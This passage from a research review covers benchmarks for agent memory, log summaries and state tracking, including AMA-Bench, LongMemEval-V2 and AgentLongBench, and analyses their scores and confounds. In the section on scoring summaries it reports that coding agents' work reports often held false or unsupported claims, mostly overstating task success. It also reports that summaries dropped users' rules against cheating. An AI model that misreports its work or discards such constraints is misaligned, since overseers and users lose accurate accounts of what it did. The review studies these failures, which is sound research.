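*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) applies the technical meaning of state abstraction to an agent's memory. Its first theorem is that several histories can share one memory state, at a loss of at most ε, exactly when a single action is within ε of the best for all of them, regardless of how similar the histories look. The theorem treats each decision on its own, so it doesn't cover a fact that is irrelevant to the next action but needed five steps later.

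In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) test a summary of the whole episode by measuring whether the agent still completes its tasks. They search for a short program that updates a compact state after each step, and give the agent that state instead of its log. This cut the text the agent had to read by up to 71% in one simulated environment and up to 57% in another. The success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full log (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3), so there was no clear loss.

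Summaries written by language models do worse on a similar test. When an agent's log gets too long for its prompt, the software around it often replaces the log with a summary, a process called compaction. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run partway through, had one of twelve models summarise the log in about a tenth of its length, and let the original agent continue from the summary. The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries from the best model, Claude Opus 5.

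Some of that drop may have other causes. An agent that has solved a task three times can still fail the fourth time, and the continuation was allowed no more actions than the successful run had needed. The environment itself preserves part of the state. When coding tasks were stopped a quarter of the way through, the agent succeeded 66.7% of the time with the unfinished code and no summary, compared with 64.0% with a summary. When they were stopped three quarters of the way through, the summary raised success from 71.9% to 86.1%.

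### Judging, copying and counting

AMA-Bench's three printed examples of abstraction questions have little in common beyond the label.

| Log | Question | Reference answer | Could a short script answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | What is the redundant loop near the end, and why is it unproductive? | Steps 26 and 29 click the same dashboard link with no state change in between, which doesn't advance the task. | Only in part |
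| BabyAI | What were the key actions and milestones from step 0 to step 3? | Done, done, done, toggle | Yes |
| TextWorld | Which actions had the agent performed by step 79, and how often? | A list of fifteen actions with counts | Yes |

The GitLab question requires judgement. A script could find that the agent takes the same action on the same page at steps 26 and 29, but a repeated action isn't always redundant. The agent with the key goes east at steps 3 and 8, and the first move was necessary. To call the GitLab clicks a loop, a reader has to decide that nothing relevant to the task changed between them. The reference answer's phrase "without a state change" also needs interpretation. Clicking a link normally opens another page, so the agent probably left the dashboard and came back. If so, the phrase must mean that the agent had made no progress on starring repositories. A script that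 looks for repeated actions would also miss wasted effort that involves no repetition, such as taking the key back to the kitchen.

The BabyAI question asks for milestones, but the reference answer copies all four actions in order and identifies no milestone. A more informative answer would be that the agent declared the task finished three times without doing anything and had made no progress by step 3. A judge comparing that with the reference might well reject it for leaving out "toggle". The question is also much like AMA-Bench's temporal inference question about the actions between steps 37 and 41 of the TextWorld log, because both answers come from printing a range of log entries.

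The TextWorld question is about counting. A few lines of code would count correctly, and probably better than the reference answer, which omits some steps. A useful summary of the log would be that the agent kept trying to put down a lampshade it wasn't holding, but that answer would receive no credit.

Counting can still be difficult for a language model that reads a long log or only parts of it. The memory system AMA-Agent prompts its model to write code whenever a question asks for a count, a complete list or a pattern such as a "redundant loop", because a few retrieved steps would give too low a number. When Zhao and colleagues removed both the code tool and the one for fetching further steps, accuracy on the human-written abstraction questions fell from 47% to 31%, a slightly larger drop than for any other question type. Code may help with many of those questions too, but the experiment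 doesn't separate the effects of the two tools.

A low abstraction score could mean that a system misjudges what matters, omits an action from a list or miscounts. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many questions call for each skill. Their ratio of question types implies about 200 computed abstraction questions, and if the two printed examples are typical, most of those involve copying or counting. The 414 questions written by people may require much more judgement, which would make the two sets poor substitutes for each other for testing abstraction.

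### Scoring a summary

Copied lists and counts have a single correct answer, so a program could score them exactly. Explanations are harder to score because AMA-Bench's yes-or-no judge has to decide whether an answer is complete, which depends on how much detail the reference answer happens to include.

Suppose the reference explanation for the key episode has four parts: the agent stood at the open drawer with the key, left without putting the key in, put it in the kitchen box, and came back without it. One system answers, "It should have put the key in the drawer right after opening it." Another answers, "It left the key in the kitchen." Both answers are reasonable and each covers about half of the reference, but a yes-or-no judge has to give each either full marks or none. If the reference had been a single sentence about the kitchen, the second answer would have passed easily and the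 first might have failed.

Checking each part separately avoids that problem. *MyPCBench* (2026), which grades agents' runs on computer tasks, uses a judge that assesses one criterion at a time. The paper reports the weighted share of criteria met and the share of tasks on which the agent met all of them. For summaries, the weighted share would distinguish an answer with three of the four parts from one with none.

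Researchers have begun to check agents' summaries in this way, though mostly summaries written for the agent itself or for its user. Some start from the summary and look for support in the log. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared the claims in 435 reports by coding agents with the logs of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%). They also examined a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated how far the task had succeeded.

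Specific criteria also helped a model find these claims. Yang, He and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and logs and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They then built a checker, also with GPT-6 Astra, that checks observations, sources of evidence, claims of completion and technical explanations. Its macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports) was 93.06%, about 13 points higher than the score with the open question. The criteria came from the same kind of conversations as the test reports, so the gain might be smaller for other agents.

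Claims about actions are easier to check than claims about outcomes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) points out that a reader can link the claim that an agent did something to the step where it did it, but a claim about an outcome needs a step that verified the outcome. For example, step 9 supports "The agent tried to put the key in the drawer", but the reply contradicts "The agent put the key in the drawer".

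A checker can also be too strict. The one in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) deletes summary entries with no apparent source in the environment's output or the previous summary. It kept only 64.2% of the entries that did have support, but the method still raised the rate at which agents solved a task in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%.

None of these checks would detect that a summary had left something out. Finding omissions requires starting from the log. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had a language model list 269 constraints that users had given coding agents in 44 real sessions. A model judge then looked for each constraint in the agent's next summary and found 81% of them. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about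 what to leave alone. A single verdict on each summary would have hidden that difference. The overall loss depends on the judge, and a model from another family put it at 24.5% instead of 19%.

Salle and colleagues also found a weakness in judging summaries by whether the agent can finish its task. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, how early the software started summarising made no clear difference to the task score, which counted only the tests the rebuilt program passed. In reinforcement learning terms, the rules weren't part of the reward, so a summary could omit them and still preserve everything the reward measured.

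Lists of criteria are difficult to design because someone has to decide what to include and how much each item counts. *Slipstream* (2026) criticises measures that compare a summary with its source for treating every fact as equally important. *CompactionRL* (2026) instead has a judge grade summaries from 0 to 5 on faithfulness and on usefulness for continuing the task, and tells the judge to consider relevance rather than the number of details. The judge therefore decides the weighting, so two judges could grade the same summary differently, and readers couldn't tell why from the grades alone.

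For environments with a backend, a program could produce some of the criteria. AMA-Bench's generator already computes the best sequence of actions. It could also calculate how many actions remain after each step, as in the table for the key episode, and record where that number first reached its minimum and where it rose. A question about lost progress would then have a definite answer that an agent couldn't get by copying or counting log entries.

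## How well systems score and where their errors arise

Zhao and colleagues tested 24 models and memory systems in early 2026, and 23 of them scored lowest on abstraction questions, which ask for a summary. The table shows the accuracy of ten of these systems on the 2,496 human-written questions. All the memory and search systems used Qwen3-32B to answer.

| System | Temporal | Dependency | Update | Abstraction | All |
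|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, log in prompt | 77.4% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 60.4% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, log in prompt | 69.5% | 71.6% | 65.8% | 62.4% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, log in prompt | 58.3% | 50.9% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, log in prompt | 61.5% | 51.8% | 49.0% | 36.6% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, log in prompt | 50.2% | 37.8% | 39.9% | 29.2% | 41.1% |
| AMA-Agent | 62.4% | 61.5% | 53.1% | 47.2% | 57.2% |
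| MemoRAG | 47.1% | 55.0% | 42.6% | 36.6% | 46.1% |
| HippoRAG2 | 45.8% | 50.8% | 44.0% | 35.4% | 44.8% |
| Similarity search | 48.4% | 49.7% | 35.2% | 30.1% | 42.3% |
| Mem0 | 20.1% | 26.5% | 21.0% | 15.2% | 21.0% |

Zhao and colleagues report in their abstract that AMA-Agent beats the strongest baseline by 11 points, but that baseline is another memory system. AMA-Agent beats the same model with the log in its prompt by only 5.4 points, and no other memory system matched that simple baseline overall.

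Of the 16 memory and search systems, 14 did better on dependency questions than on temporal ones, while six of the eight models with the log in their prompt did better on temporal ones. Memory systems often lose step numbers, which lowers their scores on temporal questions. A model can also answer some dependency questions from general knowledge of how websites or games work. That knowledge may also explain why dependency scores vary most between models. GPT-5.2 scored 43 points higher than Qwen3-8B on dependency questions, compared with 26 to 31 points higher on the other types.

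### Results from later in 2026

Newer systems have overtaken AMA-Agent. On the September 2026 version of AMA-Bench's leaderboard, VeraKV scores highest among systems running on Qwen3-32B, with 64.8%, followed by HybridFocus with 62.5%. The best plain model is still GPT-5.2, which is also the newest one listed.

In *MESA*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested their own memory system and AMA-Agent on two models, using only logs held out from training. Yang and colleagues ran all 2,496 questions with three models. Their best result, 79.2%, came from the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a memory system called TallyMem.

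Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, reran AMA-Agent and got 75.3%, 18 points above its original score. The other systems also scored higher. BM25, a keyword search, rose from 34.4% to 57.5%, and their own adaptation of Mem0 got 53.6%. Such large gains across all the systems suggest a stronger answering model. They don't name the model they used for AMA-Bench, but their main experiments, on other benchmarks, used Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their own system, VISTA, moves bulky parts of the log out of the prompt and lets the model read back the exact text later. It scored 73.1% in about a quarter of AMA-Agent's running time.

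| Source | Model | Log in prompt | AMA-Agent | Best newer system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 51.8% | 57.2% | – |
| Zhao, Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 56.6% | 65.1% (MESA) |
| Zhao, Chen and colleagues | Gemma-4-31B | 62.5% | 63.0% | 69.4% (MESA) |
| AMA-Bench leaderboard | Qwen3-32B | 51.4% | 56.9% | 64.8% (VeraKV) |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 57.6% | – | 62.3% (TallyMem) |
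| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | – | 71.1% (TallyMem) |
| Yang and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | 73.6% | – | 79.2% (TallyMem) |
| Xu and colleagues | Not named | – | 75.3% | 73.1% (VISTA) |

Scores from different papers aren't safe to compare. Qwen3-32B with the log in its prompt scored 51% to 53% in three of these sources and 65.0% in the fourth, a gap larger than most of the memory systems' gains. Yang and colleagues used the official judging prompt, so the gap may come from the model's settings or from how they shortened long logs. Zhao, Chen and colleagues used the answering model as the judge, so their two rows in the table have different judges. The table also omits the leading commercial models of late 2026, which may well score higher.

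### How AMA-Agent works

AMA-Agent's causality graph contains objects, their states, and the dependencies that a language model extracts from the log. A directed edge links two states when one depends on the other, and an undirected edge links a state to an object. An embedding model then indexes the nodes.

When a question arrives, AMA-Agent fetches the five most similar nodes, and the model decides whether they are enough to answer it. If not, it can fetch neighbouring steps from the graph or write Python code to search the original log. In a sample of 200 questions, it wrote code for 23.5% and fetched more steps for another 10%. Unlike most memory systems, AMA-Agent can use code to recover details that its memory left out.

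Replacing the graph with a similarity index lowered accuracy from 57% to 43%, and removing both search tools instead lowered it to 44%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the system needs both the graph and the tools. But plain similarity search scored 42% with no tools, so the tools seem to have added almost nothing once the graph was gone. This is puzzling because the code tool reads the original log and doesn't need the graph. Either the tools weren't available in the version without the graph, or the model hardly benefited from them.

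Removing the tools lowered the score by 13 points, a large drop given that AMA-Agent used a tool on only about a third of the questions in the sample of 200. If that sample was typical, the tools would have had to correct roughly four in ten of the answers where they were used to account for the drop.

The later MESA experiment suggests that much of the benefit comes from storing a log in several forms. Zhao, Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a summary, a timeline, a knowledge graph, a similarity index and the raw steps. The model scored 32.7% with the graph alone, 48.2% with the raw steps alone, 57.7% with the summary alone and 63.7% with all five together. A learned rule for choosing among them raised the score only to 65.1%, but also cut the amount of text by 41%. The rule could use the benchmark's question-type labels, which an ordinary user wouldn't supply.

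*Vestrum* (2026) also found a benefit from giving the model extra views of the log, which a program generates by fixed rules. Its method learns how to set up the software around a model. With these views, it scored 5.6 points higher on AMA-Bench with GPT-4o-mini than a method that only rewrites the prompt.

### Supplying the evidence steps

A wrong answer can arise when the memory system processes the log, when it searches its memory, or when the model reads the result. Zhao and colleagues tried to separate these causes using BabyAI questions, for which their generator had stored the steps containing the evidence. They gave the model those steps as raw text, then the same steps in the form each memory system stores, and then what the full system retrieved.

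| System | Raw evidence steps | Processed evidence steps | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG2 | 46% | 37% | 21% |
| Mem1 | 46% | 29% | 20% |
| A-MEM | 46% | 29% | 24% |
| MemoryBank | 46% | 27% | 26% |

Scores fell by 9 to 19 points when the model received rewritten versions of the evidence steps instead of the originals. The model had the right steps in both cases, so the drop comes from rewriting the text. This is a net effect, because a stored note sometimes helps by stating the comparison needed to answer a question.

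Running the full system lowered scores by a further 1 to 16 points. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to unreliable similarity search. That fits HippoRAG2, which passes only five passages to the model, but it can't explain the 9 points that Mem1 lost. They describe Mem1 as keeping a single running summary and giving all of it to the model for every question, so it doesn't use search. Mem1 may have lost facts as it rewrote the summary for later parts of the log, or the extra material may have distracted the model.

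MemoryBank lost only 1 point at this stage, but there were few summaries to choose from. It summarises each log in chunks of up to 5,000 tokens and retrieves six summaries, and an average-length BabyAI log has only about seven chunks.

The largest loss occurs before any memory system is involved. The model got 54% of the questions wrong even with the raw evidence steps in its prompt, so a memory system that passed on exactly those steps, unchanged, would have scored only 46%. The memory systems lost at most 26 more points.

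Some of those errors are probably reading errors, since the model has to combine about 11 steps on average to answer a BabyAI question. Others may come from the judge, from evidence sets that omit a necessary step, or from the answer key, which has at least one clear error among the few published BabyAI examples. The experiment can't separate these causes, but one way to do so would be to have several people answer the same questions from the same steps. Where they agreed with one another but not with the answer key, the key would probably be wrong.

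### The same test with logs from websites

Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) also supplied the evidence directly in *LongMemEval-V2*, and their models did much better. Their benchmark has 451 human-written questions about four web environments: an online shop, its administration pages, a forum, and ServiceNow, a platform for managing office work. A memory system receives up to about 500 logs from agents that worked in these environments, 115 million tokens in all. The answer to a typical question is in one or two of the logs.

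The questions cover how an environment works rather than what happened in one episode. Static questions cover page layouts and what a page offers. Dynamic questions cover how actions change the environment, and are the closest to state tracking. Workflow questions cover the steps of a common task. "Gotcha" questions cover recurring problems and include a screenshot and a message from an inexperienced worker. Wu and colleagues left a further group of questions, those with false premises, out of this experiment.

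| Model and evidence | Static | Dynamic | Workflow | Gotchas | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, whole logs | 56.6% | 66.8% | 71.8% | 31.0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, excerpts and notes | 90.8% | 87.9% | 75.0% | 48.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, whole logs | 66.0% | 69.6% | 69.7% | 48.4% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, excerpts and notes | 95.0% | 84.3% | 90.5% | 46.7% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with Codex, logs as files | 98.6% | 94.7% | 81.5% | 51.7% | 89.7% |

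In runs that used only the logs containing the answer, replacing whole logs with excerpts and notes raised accuracy by 21 to 23 points. The excerpts consist of the page states with the evidence and one state on either side, and the notes summarise useful procedures and pitfalls from the same logs. Accuracy rose partly because some whole logs were too long for the model. The notes may also state some answers outright, so the gain may not come from shorter text alone.

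Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored highest among the systems that did not have the relevant passages marked for them. It received the logs as files and searched them itself. It ran at a higher reasoning setting than GPT-5.4-mini did in the other runs, which may account for some of its lead over the methods that used excerpts and notes.

These scores are also evidence that the answer key is mostly correct. A score of 89.7% implies that at most about 10% of the reference answers are wrong, unless the model happened to match some wrong ones. BabyAI's score of 46% is too low to support the same conclusion.

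Gotcha questions remained hard in every format, and no score was much above half. The notes and excerpts did not help GPT-5.4-mini answer them. Apparently, a model can have the right log and still fail to recognise that a colleague's screenshot shows the same problem.

### Answers that combine many events

A model may also combine steps badly even when it receives all the relevant ones. Yang and colleagues measure this difficulty by the number of events a model has to combine to answer a question. A question about when the agent first opened a drawer may need one event, while a tally of every action in a 150-step log needs all 150. When they gave Qwen3-32B one such log in full, it miscounted five of the eight types of action.

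On a set of 804 AMA-Bench questions, a system that stores every step verbatim answered 77.1% correctly when the answer combined at most five events, but only 10.0% when it combined more than a hundred. The event counts are rough estimates because they depend on search queries written by a language model, and the group with the most events has only 40 questions.

Yang and colleagues got a similar result in a test where neither missing text nor annotator error could explain the decline in accuracy. They used a script to find the events in raw logs, so the reference answers didn't depend on an annotator or a language model, and they gave the model the whole log. The model gave the right count for every log when there were about 14 events to count, and for 80% of logs when there were about 53.

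TallyMem, the version that scored highest, leaves the counting to a program. It first turns the log into a table with one row per step. For each question, a language model writes a query that specifies which rows to select and whether to count, list or group them. The program then runs the query over the whole table, and the result goes into the prompt along with the original steps.

| | Few events | Many events |
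|---|---|---|
| Log fits in the prompt | +2 points | +16 points |
| Log doesn't fit | −5 points | +33 points |

The table shows how much the computed result changed Qwen3-32B's accuracy on 438 questions chosen for this comparison. The result can lower accuracy on simple questions, because the model may use the output of a badly written query instead of an answer it could have read directly. On the whole benchmark, TallyMem gained only 1.3 points, from 69.8% to 71.1%, since most questions don't require combining many events. Queries that selected the wrong events were the largest source of the system's remaining errors.

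### Does memory design matter more than the model?

Zhao and colleagues found that moving from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B raised accuracy by an average of only 3.8 points across memory systems, whereas changing the memory system could shift it by as much as 45 points.

The 3.8 points are the average effect of one increase in size within a single model family, whereas the 45 points are the range between the worst and best of many memory designs, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The range across models is also wide. With the log in the prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 31 points higher than Qwen3-8B. Moving from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B added 10.7 points in that setting, nearly three times the 3.8-point average across memory systems.

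A memory system that discards much of the log can hide differences between models, because even a strong model can't answer from facts it never receives. Mem0, Mem1 and A-MEM all scored lower with the larger Qwen model than with the smaller one (21.0% versus 27.7% for Mem0). AMA-Agent, which can go back to the original log, scored 8 points higher with the larger model.

Yang and colleagues ran the same systems on three models, which allows a fairer comparison. Using TallyMem instead of putting the log in the prompt added between 4.7 and 6.1 points. Replacing Qwen3-8B with gpt-oss-120b added 16 points with the log in the prompt and 17 with TallyMem. With Qwen3-32B, however, Mem0 scored 47 points lower than TallyMem. A poor memory system can therefore lower scores more than a small model does, but among systems that preserve the log, the choice of model made the bigger difference.

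More elaborate processing doesn't reliably help either. In the same runs, keyword search scored 46.1%, compared with 38.8% for A-MEM's linked notes and 36.1% for a running summary. *MemoWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 systems on AMA-Bench's web tasks. Plain retrieval scored highest at 44.9%, while the paper's own system scored 43.6%.

Differences in context window size complicate the comparison between models. Qwen3-32B has a window of 32,768 tokens, of which Zhao and colleagues reserved about 4,000 for the answer. The middle of the average research log had to be cut to fit, so the model saw about a tenth of it. GPT-5.2's 400,000-token window could hold an average research log in full, but not the longest ones.

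The cut removes a lot of evidence. In a sample of 720 questions, 63% of the supporting evidence was in the middle three fifths of the log.

However, a larger window did not guarantee a higher score. Qwen2.5-14B-1M, which can read about a million tokens, scored 46.4%, while Qwen3-14B, a newer model of the same size, scored 46.6% with a window of 32,768 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also accepts about a million tokens, did no better than Qwen3-32B. GPT-5.2's lead therefore probably comes from both understanding the text better and fitting more of it in its window.

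### Longer logs

On AMA-Bench's computed questions, the long-context baseline did well on short logs, but its accuracy fell sharply beyond 32K tokens. AMA-Agent's accuracy stayed fairly steady up to 128K. Zhao and colleagues present this as a limitation of fixed context windows, which is supported by the fact that the drop begins where logs exceed the Qwen models' window and are truncated. At 128K tokens, the baseline received less than a quarter of the log. The drop therefore shows the effect of missing text and is little evidence of how well a model reads a long log that it has in full.

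Yang and colleagues compared their system, which stores and selects original steps, with a long-context baseline across five models. When the log fitted in the prompt, the system changed accuracy by between −2.3 and +5.5 points. When it didn't fit, the system raised accuracy by 8.7 to 15.0 points. Even with logs that fitted, the system's accuracy fell from 82% to 43% when questions required combining many events rather than few.

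Scores fall less when more logs are added than when an answer involves more events. Wu and colleagues tested memory systems with 100 logs (about 25 million tokens) and with roughly 500. Qwen3.5-9B gave the final answer in every test, using at most 200,000 tokens from the memory system.

| Memory system | 100 logs | About 500 logs |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity search over page states and notes | 51.0% | 45.9% |
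| AgentRunbook-R | 58.6% | 57.0% |
| Codex | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| AgentRunbook-C | 74.9% | 70.1% |

Wu and colleagues' own systems are AgentRunbook-R, which keeps separate indexes of page states, events and notes, and AgentRunbook-C, which gives Codex instructions and helper scripts for searching the files. Most of the additional logs are irrelevant to a given question, so they make the evidence harder to find but no harder to read. The coding agents were more accurate than similarity search but slower, taking about two to three minutes per question compared with well under a second.

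The advantage of a searchable log over a summary also depends on the question. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to summarise its history whenever its context window filled up. In one version, called GrepMem, the model could also search a complete text log for exact words and patterns. On a test of looking up stored values and counting entries in service logs, with up to 968,000 tokens of input, GrepMem scored 95% to 97%, while summaries alone scored at most 21%. On AMA-Bench, the two approaches did not differ significantly for any question type or log length after training. A request for a stored value contains the exact name to search for, but when the question is why an agent failed, the model usually has to work out what to look for.

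## Correct answers that do not require keeping track of the state

A system can answer correctly without following how the environment changed if it finds a stored value by searching for its exact name, as GrepMem did. Some questions don't require tracking because they include the relevant background. A model can also answer some seemingly sound questions without tracking by using what it already knows, a program, or a later part of the log.

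| Route | Question about the key episode | Why it works | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Could the agent have opened the drawer before unlocking it? | Locked drawers don't open. | Withhold the log, or replace familiar names |
| Program | How many times did the agent go east? | A script can count the lines that say "go east". | Keep only questions that simple scripts get wrong |
| Hindsight | Where was the key after step 0? | Step 1 shows it in the box. | Cut the log after the step in question |
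| Reconstruction | Where was the key after step 6? | The reader can go back to step 2 once the question arrives. | Take the log away before asking |

### Answering without the log

The easiest way to check whether a model needs the log is to ask the questions without it. In LongMemEval-V2, Wu and colleagues did this with seven leading models. Each model saw only the question and any accompanying screenshot, and was told to answer "unknown" instead of guessing. Kimi-K2.5 had the best overall score, 14.1%, and GPT-5.2 scored 4.7%.

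These overall scores are inconsistent with the scores by question type. Kimi-K2.5's scores imply that more than half of the questions are about workflows, but the scores of Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model that took the same test, imply that at most about a tenth are. The conclusion still holds because no model reached 20% on static, dynamic or workflow questions.

GPT-5.4-mini scored 4.5% without the logs and 65.3% with them. The difference, 60.8%, is the minimum share of questions that it answered correctly only with the logs.

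The "gotcha" questions, which are about recurring problems, are an exception. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 37.9% of them correctly without any log, and no system that had the right logs scored much above 50%. The marking probably contributes to this. The judge accepts any answer that contains at least one correct point from the reference and contradicts none of the others, so sensible general advice about a web form that isn't working as expected can pass.

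The low scores on the other types are partly a result of how Wu and colleagues chose the questions. Their annotators found that models could answer many candidate questions from knowledge of the public versions of the software. They therefore kept a question only if at least two of four strong models got it wrong, and they rewrote many others. Sometimes they used a model's wrong answers as the false options in a multiple-choice question. The 14.1% shows that this filtering worked, but it does not apply to unfiltered questions. The instruction not to guess also lowered the scores, since the benchmark includes true-or-false questions that models would get right half the time by guessing.

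### Replacing names with symbols

A model can read part of the log and fill in the rest from what it already knows, and withholding the log doesn't detect this. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang et al., 2026) tested for it by removing every familiar name.

The logs come from a guessing game in which the environment picks a hidden Pokémon and the agent tries to identify it over many rounds. In each round, the agent uses a search tool to find Pokémon with certain attributes and then guesses one. The environment marks each attribute of the guess as right or wrong and indicates whether numbers are too high or too low. In one example, the agent guesses Kirlia and learns that both of Kirlia's types are wrong and that its base stat total of 278 is too low. A rule-based program acts as the agent. It sometimes drops old conditions from its searches, which makes it less efficient and the logs longer.

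The hidden Pokémon never changes. What changes is the set of candidates that fit the evidence so far, so a player has to keep track of a belief state. If Rᵢ is the list that the tool returns in round i, the candidates left after n rounds are

R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ.

The benchmark has eight tasks. In the one called Intersection, the model has to name the single candidate that remains.

The tool's concise output format returns only the Pokémon that meet all the conditions in a search, so a long log can contain hundreds of rounds. Its verbose format returns a full list for each condition, so a log of the same length has far fewer rounds. In the Intersection task, the model has to combine lists from the whole history when the output is concise, but only the lists from one round when it is verbose.

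Fang and colleagues then made a second version of the logs that keeps the structure of the game but replaces each Pokémon's name with a symbol such as "Item_84" and its attributes with codes. On the Intersection task with concise output, GPT-4.1 scored roughly 30% to 40% on the shorter logs with real names. With symbols, it scored close to zero, as did nearly every other model. Each log length has only 50 Intersection questions, but a drop from 15 or 20 correct answers to almost none is too large to be chance.

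Fang and colleagues conclude that the models had been relying on associations between familiar names and attributes. A model that knows Pokémon well could recall which one fits the environment's feedback from a few rounds, without combining the tool's lists. This is plausible, but symbols may also be harder to read, since "Item_84" is easier to confuse with "Item_48" than "Abra" is with "Zygarde". Shuffling the real names, so that each is paired with another Pokémon's attributes, could separate the two explanations. The text would be as easy to read as before, but prior knowledge would lead to wrong answers.

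The results for the other tasks suggest that the amount of text matters a lot. For each question, Fang and colleagues estimated how many tokens a model must read to find and combine the evidence. The table shows GPT-4.1's accuracy on logs of 128K tokens.

| Tool output | Question is about | Tokens to go through | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose | The environment's feedback | 536 | 68.2% |
| Concise | The environment's feedback | 2,044 | 47.3% |
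| Concise | The tool's output | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Verbose | The tool's output | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Accuracy falls as the number of tokens rises. Fang and colleagues attribute the lower score on feedback questions in the concise format to the difficulty of maintaining a state over hundreds of rounds. But some of these questions only require counting how often a value appeared in the feedback or finding the round with the largest number. More rounds mean more entries to count or compare, which is already difficult for models when there is no state to track.

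### Letting a program do the work

Symbols stop a model from using prior knowledge, but a model that can run code doesn't need that knowledge. The tool's output is structured data, so a few lines of Python can extract the lists and intersect them. Short scripts could also answer the other seven tasks, which ask, for example, for the two items that follow a given item in a list.

The Codex coding agent got its high scores in LongMemEval-V2 by working with log files in this way. To find the evidence among about 500 logs, it ran an average of 21.8 commands per question, searching the files, reading them directly or scanning them with improvised Python scripts. On the dynamic questions, the type closest to state tracking, Codex scored 25 points higher than GPT-5.4-mini did with the same logs in its prompt, though Codex also ran at a higher reasoning setting.

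Whether a script avoids state tracking depends on what it does. To find out where the brass key is after step 9, a model could write any of these:

- A script that prints the last line containing "key". That line is the failed attempt at step 9, so it can mislead.
- A script that prints every line containing "key". The model still has to read them in order and work out which actions succeeded.
- A script that stores the key's location in a variable and updates it after each successful "take" or "put". The program now tracks the state, and the model's contribution is knowing the rules.

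A correct answer from the last script is good evidence that the model understands how the game works, but no evidence that it could follow the key through the log without help. That may not matter if the agent can also run code when it acts, but otherwise the test overstates how well the agent can keep track of the state.

Testing a system with and without its code tool shows how much it depends on programs. Benchmark makers can also filter the questions. Fan and colleagues did this for conversations, keeping only scenarios that at least one simple rule-based reader got wrong. For agent logs, the rules could include "take the latest mention" and "count every attempt as a success". Li and colleagues describe a model that made the second mistake. Asked how often the agent in the survival game Crafter had collected wood, it counted how often the agent had tried to chop it.

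### Reading the log backwards

A reader with the complete log can use later steps to work out an earlier state. This can help a lot even when nothing in the log states the answer. Take the example from Kaelbling and colleagues of four squares in a row, with the goal in the third. After the first move east, the agent hasn't seen the goal, and the probabilities for squares one, two and four are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. Now suppose it moves east again and does see the goal. It can only have come from square two, by moving the intended way (probability 0.9), or from square four, by slipping the opposite way (probability 0.1). The chance that it was on square two after the first move is therefore

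0.45 × 0.9 / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The agent could be only 45% sure of its position at the time, but a reader who sees one more step can be 90% sure. Statisticians call the first calculation filtering and the second smoothing. An agent choosing its next action can only use filtering, because the later observations don't exist yet.

To prevent smoothing, a benchmark can cut the log at the step the question is about. When building questions, Fang and colleagues choose a target round and include the history only up to that point. *TrajLong* also cuts its logs, so that a later read of a file can't reveal its contents.

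EMemBench has a setting that looks similar, in which questions and answers cover only the first part of an episode, such as steps 1 to 50, so that episodes of different lengths can be compared. Li and colleagues found that some question types became harder in this setting, and they suggest that models had trouble picking out the evidence from those steps. That explanation makes sense only if the models could still see the rest of the log, in which case they could also have used later steps to work out their answers.

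### Maintaining a state and reconstructing it

Even when the log is cut, a reader can still look back through what remains. A system that maintains the state updates its account after every step, before it receives a question, while one that reconstructs the state keeps the log and works out only what a question requires once it is asked. Both may report that the key was in the agent's hand after step 6, so the answer alone doesn't show which system produced it.

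In Li and colleagues' main test, each system played a game and then answered questions about its own episode. In a second test, GPT-4.1 played each text game once, and every system answered the same questions about the frozen logs. All the systems ran on GPT-5.1. With the log in its prompt and no external memory, GPT-5.1 did better on the frozen logs than on its own episodes, while the memory systems, especially LangMem and A-MEM, did better on their own. The gaps were larger for temporal questions and for those that combine several facts.

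Li and colleagues explain that a fixed log favours models that can reconstruct answers from text, whereas memory systems are closer to their intended use when they store information during play. The first half of this explanation has a problem, because the model without external memory was reconstructing answers from text in both tests. When it answered questions about its own episode, it also had the log in its prompt, and it carried nothing else over from playing. Its lower score on its own episodes must therefore come from the logs or the questions about them.

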